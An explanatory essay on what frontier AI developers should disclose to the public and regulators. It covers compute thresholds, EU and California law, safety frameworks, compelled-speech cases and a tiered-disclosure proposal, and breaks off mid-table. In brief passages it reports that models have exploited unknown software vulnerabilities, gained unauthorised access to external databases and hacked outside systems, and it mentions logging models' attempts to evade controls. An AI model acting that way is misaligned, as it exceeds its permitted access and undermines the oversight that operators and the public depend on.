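# What frontier AI developers owe the public and regulators: disclosure, voluntary commitments and binding rules

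## Frontier AI developers, what they know, and who is told

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. General-purpose means that one model can write software, summarise a contract, help plan an experiment and operate other computer programs, and that other businesses can build products on it. The companies that train these models, called developers, learn a great deal about what went into them, what they can do, how they fail and how well their safeguards hold. Outsiders can see very little of this. Since 2023 governments and companies have argued over how much developers should disclose, to whom and how early. The answers so far range from unenforceable promises to rules backed by fines set as a share of global turnover.

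Few companies develop frontier AI. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The companies on such a list change more slowly than the models, which go out of date within months. Universities have nearly disappeared from the field. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 notable new models (a wider category than frontier models) to industry and one to academia, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the lead. The leading companies also publish less than they used to. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld the parameter count, dataset size and training time for several of the largest models.

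### Why laws count computation

A law about frontier models has to say which models it covers, and "among the most capable" is no use to a company lawyer who needs an answer before training begins. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. During training the developer feeds in text cut into fragments called tokens, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations on the way through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. That gives the usual estimate:

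training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is 10²⁶. This model would be at twelve times the EU threshold and 20% above California's.

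The formula counts only active parameters because many large models route each token through only part of the network, so counting every parameter would overstate the computation. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers uses the total because it gives the formula for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. On the annex's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), the example would require about 28,000 chips for 100 days. Whichever method developers use, the Commission tolerates an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. The true number in the example could therefore be as low as 8.4 × 10²⁵, which is still far above the European threshold but below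 the Californian one.

FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's detailed comparison of state and international rules, mixes them up.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the standard case for basing thresholds on training compute. Researchers have found patterns, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction errors shrink as compute grows, and fewer errors tend to mean more capability. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also spares small firms. Direct estimates of risk, or tests of what a model can do, are closer to what legislators care about, but they come late and take far more work. *Risk thresholds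 for frontier AI* (2024) likewise notes that compute is relatively easy to measure but even further removed from risk than capabilities are. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with safeguards chosen based on what that closer look finds.

A compute threshold can miss capable models. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. The European count includes training done after the main run but leaves out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one has learned, so the smaller model can have abilities that its own total does not reflect.

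A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so its threshold rises as models use more compute, while the legal thresholds stay fixed. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10²⁶ was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The paper projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, few of which would be near the frontier by then. Both laws allow some flexibility. Under the EU rules, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exemption. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

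### One model, from training to incident

Suppose a developer trains the model in the example, and that no disclosure rule of any kind applies.

During training, the developer knows the data and its origins, the compute, the design and the scores of intermediate versions. Future users do not know that the model exists. Nor do regulators or external assessors (outside organisations that test models or check safety claims) unless somebody tells them, and rivals can only guess from chip orders and job adverts. Some of this information may remain undisclosed after release. Epoch AI, for example, had to estimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores. Developers can feasibly publish this figure. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the Thomson model family, breaks compute down by training stage using the Commission's hardware method, although for the larger model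 it relies on chip-utilisation rates measured on the smaller one.

In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own staff start using the model, often before the public can. The model writes code, runs experiments and may help to build its successor. Sexton reports that AI wrote nearly all the code of two products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. The developer can record everything the model did with access to company systems, including any attempt to get around the controls. Outside the company, users and assessors have no product to test, regulators have no event to react to, and rivals notice at most that the company has sped up. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to address this gap from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would require developers to report how they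 use AI to build new models.

Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and tries to break its own safeguards. It sees every result, including embarrassing ones and those from versions without safeguards. An external assessor sees only what its contract allows, which might be a near-final version for a couple of weeks, or nothing. Regulators also depend on developers' goodwill. According to CSIS, by mid-2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, but these were voluntary. Developers still tell users and rivals nothing at this stage.

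Once a model is released, outsiders can learn a little more of what its developer knows. Users find out what it does well and badly in their own work, rivals run it through benchmarks, and assessors and regulators can open an account and look for ways around the safeguards. But according to Stanford HAI, the most common form of release in 2025 was access through a software interface that the developer controls. People with only this kind of access cannot inspect the weights, the training data or the version without safeguards, and they cannot know which tests the developer ran but did not report.

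Some months later a criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The developer may be able to tell from its logs which account was responsible, which safeguard failed and whether the same method has worked for anyone else. The hospital knows it was attacked but may never learn that a model helped. Regulators find out if the hospital or a journalist tells them. The assessor who approved the safeguard does not hear that it failed. Rival developers may well have the same weakness in their models but have no particular reason to look for it. A company has obvious reasons to stay silent about such an incident, but silence probably does more direct harm to third parties here than at any earlier stage.

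### What there is to disclose

People arguing about transparency often fail to distinguish four things: how a developer made the model, what the model can do, what harm could follow, and what the developer has done about it. For example, a model might be trained on virology papers (development) and be able to correct a novice's failed laboratory procedure (capability). The risk that it helps someone make a biological weapon also depends on how many people would want such help, whether they can access the model and what else they would need. Mitigations include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and monitoring accounts. A company can disclose a lot about one of these four things and nothing about the others, such as by publishing many benchmark scores without saying whether its filters work.

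Evidence about capabilities comes largely from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Evaluators pick a threat, such as breaking into a corporate network, and turn it into tasks with checkable outcomes. They decide which tools, how much time and how many attempts the model gets, score the results, and compare the score with a reference point, such as a skilled person's performance or a threshold the company set in advance.

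How a model is tested matters as much as its score. A model trained to refuse may fail a hacking test that it has the ability to pass, so evaluators want a version with minimal guardrails. METR, a non-profit that tests models, notes that the European Union's code of practice provides for such a version where security permits, along with the model's written-out reasoning, and recommends at least twenty business days of access. A pass is good evidence that the model can do the task, but a fail is weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools or more attempts might change the result.

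A system card, also called a model card, is the document in which a developer reports its tests, the risks and the safeguards when it releases a model. California's law sets minimum disclosures at release, and a system card can meet them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, developers must publish the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus a few contact details. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their own safety policies. None of these items concerns training data or compute.

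The European counterpart must describe the model's architecture and justify accepting the remaining risks, but developers send it to the AI Office, the EU's enforcement body, and publish at most a summary. Developers write both documents. An outsider with enough access could repeat a capability evaluation, but a system card is a company's own account of which evaluations it ran and how it interpreted the results.

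### Promise, code, duty, licence

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. If the developer in the example breaks a voluntary commitment to publish its risk assessment, its reputation may suffer somewhat, but no authority can enforce the promise itself. Safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say which capabilities they would treat as dangerous, began as voluntary commitments.

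Companies can choose whether to sign the European code of practice, but the duties in the AI Act bind them either way. Signing gives a company a simpler way to prove compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act and, the European Commission warns, may face more requests for information. Fines for breaking the Act's duties on these models can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

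Under a disclosure law such as California's, a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a required disclosure. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But no official has to approve the contents of the risk assessment, so a developer that truthfully reports alarming results may still release the model if it follows its own published framework. Under licensing, the model stays off the market until an authority approves it, so a developer that withheld its risk assessment from the authority could not expect to be allowed to sell the model.

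### From July 2023 to December 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would report publicly on what the models could and could not do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the European Union enacted its AI Act that June. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the next month Newsom signed SB 53, a much less strict bill than SB 1047. New York's similar RAISE Act followed in December, the same month Trump ordered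 a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored government review before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Illinois adopted a law requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to impose fines under the AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of 4 December, one of them a full licensing regime. By then a White House task force had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

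People take five positions on these instruments. Some think companies should govern themselves. Others want the law to require disclosure and verify it, the approach named in the title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing California's law. A third group favors the European Union's approach, in which a regulator sets and enforces the duties. A fourth wants government to test and approve models before release, and a fifth thinks the duties will hold only if countries agree on them. Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether companies keep their voluntary promises, whether outsiders can judge the risk from what developers disclose, and whether legal requirements change what companies do.

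## Why developers might owe disclosure, and what they may keep secret

Four of the five positions would have governments make developers hand over information they might prefer to keep. Companies keep most of what they know to themselves, and usually nobody thinks this wrongs anyone, so the demand needs a justification. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers of frontier models impose risks on people who have not agreed to them.
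2. Those people, or their governments, need information in order to respond, and only the developers have it.
3. Developers can disclose the information in a way that does more good than harm.
4. Therefore, developers owe it to them.

The conclusion also relies on the moral principle that anyone who exposes others to a serious risk without their consent owes them the information they need to protect themselves, as long as providing it isn't too burdensome. Most people would accept this in ordinary cases. For example, a company that stores explosives beside a school should tell the school and the fire brigade, even if nothing has ever gone wrong and the company has the right to store them there. Most objections to disclosure by AI developers are about whether the risk is serious enough or the burden too great.

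### Have people agreed to the risks?

People who use a model have at least clicked to accept its terms of service, but the model can also harm people who have agreed to nothing, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with its help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, contrasts AI with seat belts and tobacco. People can cut their own risk a good deal by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but they can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once it is in wide use.

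Nobody individually consents to the risks from lorries or power stations. If people consent at all, they do so through their legislators, who know roughly how many people lorries kill and allow lorries anyway. Legislators can't consent on the public's behalf to an AI risk they know nothing about. So the lack of individual consent is a better argument for disclosure than for restrictions.

The risk also has to be serious, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some of the evidence has become stronger. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Disclosure is a fairly undemanding way to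 get more evidence, so uncertainty about the risk is a reason for modest disclosure duties, but it can't justify very burdensome ones. The argument doesn't apply to a model that clearly can't do much harm.

### What developers know and others don't

Bommasani and colleagues think developers have the fullest picture of their models' capabilities and risks, but can't fully understand those risks alone. Outside researchers are more numerous, more varied and more independent. Yet companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for it. Developers can therefore disclose some relevant information by handing over documents, such as the results of tests run before release. Other information doesn't exist yet because no outsider has had the chance to look for it, and developers would have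 to let other people test their models to produce it.

The history of tobacco offers mixed evidence that disclosing risks helps people respond to them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. But independent studies had also linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the companies' lobbying still helped limit the first mandatory warning, in 1966, to a single line. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't attribute the same motives to AI companies. They conclude that disclosure is necessary but not enough, and that someone independent has to check what companies say.

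The recipient must also be able to act on the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for how developers could share safety information, calls for government recipients to have secure storage, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act. Without these, disclosure could become what some scholars call "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot and nothing changes.

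Some advocates appeal to a right to know that doesn't depend on physical danger. A legal fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute, quoted in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". This is more convincing as a point about accountability than as a literal rule, which would apply to every company with a secret. People can't hold a company responsible for decisions they can't see, and how much they need to see depends on what they can do about it. A user choosing between chatbots needs less information than a voter deciding whether to support a new law, and both need less than an official deciding whether a safeguard is adequate.

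### Liability, other industries and cost

Someone could accept all this and still want to leave the matter to the courts. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, they already have a reason to be careful, and no official needs to read their test results.

But courts tend to act late. The four largest tobacco companies settled in 1998, more than four decades after the early studies, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues also recall the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses the worm had used remained. With AI, the hospital also can't sue a developer if it never learns that a model was involved, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*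 doubt that anyone could sue before the harm occurs.

Liability probably works better alongside disclosure than instead of it. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers with good, independently verified safety practices to face less litigation. Kolt and colleagues are more worried, because a company that must disclose its test results and could be sued over them might test less rigorously. They suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability that arises from reporting. This protection should cover reporting but not the underlying harm, because otherwise victims would lose compensation so that the government could be better informed.

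The objection that other industries owe less disclosure holds for most software companies, but not for industries whose failures can kill people. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in the United States, aircraft incidents are reported to one federal agency and vehicle defects to another, while a joint system collects reports of adverse events after vaccination. Kolt and colleagues add that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Frontier developers arguably owe less at present than these industries do. But many of these precedents involve reporting to an authority, so they don't show that companies must tell everyone. A legal duty to report may also not be enough, since compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions appears to be low.

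The cost of reporting is a more practical worry, because much of it is the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% at one with sales of $10 million. Bommasani and colleagues accept that badly designed requirements could favour incumbents, and recommend thresholds. The compute thresholds already exclude nearly all small companies, and California's revenue threshold exempts smaller frontier developers from the longer list of disclosures. Developers also produce much of the information for their own use, and have to write incident reports only when incidents occur. Duplication seems a bigger problem than the length of any one report. A developer might have to describe the same test in different formats for California, New York and Brussels, which would add expense but no new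 information.

### Attackers and competitors

Publishing safety information can be dangerous. If a report explains exactly which request got past a model's filters, readers can use the same request until the developer fixes them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can still safely publish general descriptions of risks, especially ones that other models have already shown, and should give details of specific weaknesses first to whoever can fix them. They cite computer security, where relying on nobody finding a flaw has worked badly.

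That experience applies only partly to AI. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, publishing the details does little harm. But no fix can make a working recipe for a pathogen safe, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some details should therefore stay secret permanently. Methods for getting around one model's safeguards often work on others, so a developer that has fixed its own model should warn its rivals before publishing the method.

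Companies could still too easily withhold anything unwelcome in the name of security. A reasonable test is whether the information would let an attacker do something they couldn't do before. The steps of a laboratory procedure would, so a company could keep them secret. The company should usually disclose that a model crossed its own danger threshold, and which outside organisation checked the result, because neither fact would normally help an attacker.

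Trade secrets deserve some protection too. A developer may have spent a great deal finding out which data and training methods work, and publishing the findings would let competitors use them without paying for the research. It would also help developers who take less care over safety, so commercial secrecy partly serves public safety. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers publish what their competitors already know and give more sensitive material to the government, provided the government can keep it secure. State laws such as SB 53 let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

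Companies can define trade secrets very broadly. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued, arguing that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and so violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The summaries don't reveal much. An illustrator might learn the source of a dataset and when it was collected, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A rival might get a useful hint about where to look for data, but could hardly rebuild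 Grok from it.

Kolt and colleagues rightly list damage to reputation separately from intellectual property. A safety result isn't a trade secret just because customers would leave after reading it, and the fact that they would leave might be a good reason to publish it.

### Compelled speech

In the United States a company can also object that a disclosure law forces it to speak. The First Amendment limits laws that make people say things as well as laws that stop them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply:

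- **Strict scrutiny:** the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
- **Intermediate scrutiny,** or the *Central Hudson* test: the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* standard,** from a Supreme Court case of 1985: the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that reach this test survive it.

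The last two apply only to commercial speech, which roughly means advertising and other speech connected with a sale. Judges disagree about how much further the category extends, and about whether *Zauderer* covers any disclosures besides those that correct misleading advertisements.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), decided by the federal appeals court that covers California, the Ninth Circuit, shows how much depends on which test a court applies. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction against the relevant provisions. It reasoned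 in part that companies had to "recast" their moderation practices in prescribed language (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). Sokhansanj and Arnold read the decision as still allowing laws that require companies to disclose policies they already have.

xAI makes a similar free-speech claim against the training-data law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But Bernal declined to use *Zauderer*, applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". On appeal, the Knight Institute's brief, summarised on its page about *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws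 help people make informed decisions as consumers and as citizens. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling on 18 November, and as of 28 November, Popular AI reports, the court had not published a decision.

Nine days before that hearing date, the same court ruled on climate disclosure, and its reasoning could matter more for frontier AI than the facts of xAI's case do. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the judges let California require large companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions but not their climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), explains that a company's past emissions are facts, and the rule requiring their disclosure passed intermediate scrutiny. The risk reports called for predictions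 about an uncertain future and value judgements on a politically contested subject, so the court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law requiring them probably failed it.

By that reasoning, laws that require developers to report test scores and past incidents look fairly safe from legal challenge. SB 53's requirement to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk looks more vulnerable because such assessments are predictions, though they are often what readers most need. California could answer that under SB 53 each developer writes its own safety framework and reports the assessment it made, whereas AB 587 made companies address categories the state chose. The climate ruling is also preliminary and doesn't concern AI. In it, the court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly, which opponents of regulation may not like. Applied to AI, this would make it easier for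 a state to restrict a dangerous model than to make the developer describe the danger.

The First Amendment limits what American governments can compel. It doesn't settle what developers owe people, and it doesn't bind the European Union.

### Who should get what

Worries about attackers and competitors are mostly about who receives the information, so tiered disclosure addresses them by giving different recipients different amounts. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would give governments the most, including training methods, compute, planned training runs and expected uses. Independent experts and other developers would get risk assessments, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, and could have its name removed from damaging reports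 before rivals saw them. The proposal does not settle when developers should report, which could be, for instance, a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model reaches a certain level of capability.

Their scheme has no tier for the public. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm and governments have limited staff. Also, if only officials know about a danger, nobody else can tell whether they have ignored it, and they may have their own reasons to keep quiet. Checking the government is even harder when the rules themselves are secret, as with the White House's unpublished framework for testing models.

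A sensible division would give the public a developer's conclusions and enough about its methods to judge them, and give authorities the evidence. External assessors need access to the model as well as documents, although their contracts may let the developer redact what they publish. Other developers need whatever would help them protect their own models and the people those models could harm. For four difficult kinds of information, that would mean roughly the following:

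| Information | Public | Authorities | External assessors | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps novices with biological weapons | The overall finding and the safeguards, at release | Full results, before release | Full results, and access to test the safeguards | The type of ability and which safeguards worked |
| A list of unpatched software flaws | The model's ability now, each flaw after repair | Serious flaws, to agencies that defend networks | A sample, to check the claim | The ability, plus any flaws in their own software |
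| Capabilities of an unreleased model | Serious dangers to outsiders now, the rest at release | Dangerous abilities and internal uses, when found | Access before wide internal use | Dangers their own models may soon share |
| Training methods | A summary of data sources | Whatever bears on the risk | Whatever a test requires | Safety techniques |

In the biological case, the public mainly needs to know how much a model adds to what people could already do without AI, which Kolt and colleagues want developers to report. A developer could publish that novices completed a task twice as often with the model as with a search engine, without naming the pathogen or the step where the model helped. Malicious people would still learn which model to try, but that seems acceptable if the safeguards are good and the developer controls access. A developer that plans to release the weights for download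 should tell the authorities while they can still object, because no one can add a safeguard to every copy afterwards.

The people who most urgently need to know about **software flaws** are those who maintain the affected software, but the table omits them. They need the details first because only they can write the repair. In their cybersecurity appendix, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give governments, rival developers and independent experts descriptions of incidents in which a model discovered new vulnerabilities. If those descriptions included full technical detail, far too many people would learn which systems they could attack and how. Rivals need to know that models can now find such flaws, and about how many, but not where they are. Governments attack networks as well as defend them, so it matters which agency receives the details. The developer should also set a deadline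 for publication, because otherwise a slow maintainer could leave users uninformed indefinitely.

An **unreleased model** already exposes outsiders to some risk if it can act on systems outside the company or if thieves could steal its weights. Bommasani and colleagues note that biosecurity rules cover research inside an institution whether or not it releases anything. The duty to report should therefore depend on what the model can do and how the company uses it, not on the launch date. Companies have some reason to object to early public announcements, which could reveal their plans and move their share prices. A confidential report to an authority avoids most of these problems. The public has a stronger claim to know that a company is running a model it considers dangerous than to get advance notice of ordinary improvements, such as better translation.

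Developers have the strongest case for keeping **training methods** secret. Knowing them would rarely help the public avoid harm, but it would help competitors a lot. A summary of data sources is different, because some of the people who want it are artists whose work, or users whose personal information, went into the model. They have a claim to it even if the model is safe. Safety training is harder to classify. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a way to make a better product, so it could belong in the government-only tier or in the one that rivals can see. Developers will tend to call such techniques trade secrets, but if a technique prevents serious harm and other developers lack it, keeping it secret leaves the public exposed to that harm from the other developers' models.

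## The view that companies should govern themselves

A developer could share everything in that table without any law requiring it. The Trump administration thinks developers should keep deciding for themselves what to test, fix and publish, at least for now. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Several chief executives share the administration's view, as do analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, though the analysts have reservations.

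### The case for it

Developers understand their models better than any official does. Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for somebody to "get into these models" because "they're very complex" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies, probably at lower salaries. This is a good reason for developers to run the tests and build the safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them do so unchecked. American aviation regulators used similar reasoning for decades to let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, mostly with good results. They did the same with Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

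Rules written now may also soon be out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. In a Washington Examiner column, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, warns against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". The companies' own experience supports this. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and revised it four times by July, twice changing its definition of automated AI research, and no legislature could keep up with that pace. Putting a list of specific tests into a statute would therefore be a mistake, but a law like SB 53 avoids the problem because developers write their own frameworks and can update them.

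Customers and investors can punish a careless company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "safety is how trust is earned" (quoted by Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). There is some evidence that companies hold back. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September over safety concerns, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model". But customers can only react to what they hear about. The next day The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Reputation also gives less protection to people who aren't customers,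 such as the patients of the hospital in the earlier example. Anyone who relies on reputation to discipline developers therefore has a reason to want more disclosure.

Finally, companies' voluntary practice can show legislators what to require. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, other developers adopted the idea, and two years later California made large developers publish one. Legislators in 2023 would hardly have known what to require. This seems the best of the four arguments, but it supports self-governance only as a temporary stage, and its advocates rarely suggest how to tell when that stage is over.

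Some of the companies don't want self-governance to last. OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. The Cato Institute's support has limits too. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the companies' September agreement with Trump a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Cato's headline on the White House's scheme for testing models was that a voluntary, unpublished framework "Won't Reassure Anyone" (*Cato’s Londoño*).

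### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, a company names a worrying capability, tests whether a model has it, works out which safeguards the capability requires, and then decides whether to go ahead.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers models that would let a well-funded team develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level in each. According to The Decoder, a risk must be plausible, measurable,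 severe, novel and irreversible to be tracked. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic has two criteria for judging whether AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. One is that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that the rate of progress has doubled and Anthropic finds it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple their computing power and also get three times as much out of each unit through better algorithms. Effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the rate means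 fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. Since July, the company has specified that this second criterion isn't met if AI tools are merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so AI could be doing a large share of the research without meeting it.

The company then tests the model, but the result is often unclear. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Companies can deal with the uncertainty by assuming that a model has the dangerous capability. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*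 (2026). Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its critical levels so that it is warned while it still has time to prepare.

Safeguards protect a model against misuse and theft. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security controls for the weights. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. Neither company can specify precisely how good the safeguards must be. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's attention to the dangers of misaligned models used inside the company but complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mention no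 level of assurance.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body reviews the written case for safety. So at all three companies, the people who can hold back a model work for or answer to a company that would earn money by releasing it.

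If the virology model described earlier crossed Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, the company would apply its filters and security controls, test whether experts could get past them, and release the model if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the filters kept failing, one would expect the company to delay the release. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, but since February its commitment to delay has covered only particular competitive situations.

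The three companies promise to publish different things:

| Company | What it promises to publish | When | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones, with its reasons for going ahead, plus a roadmap of safety goals | Every three to six months, with extra reports on some new models | Required for some reports, otherwise an aim |
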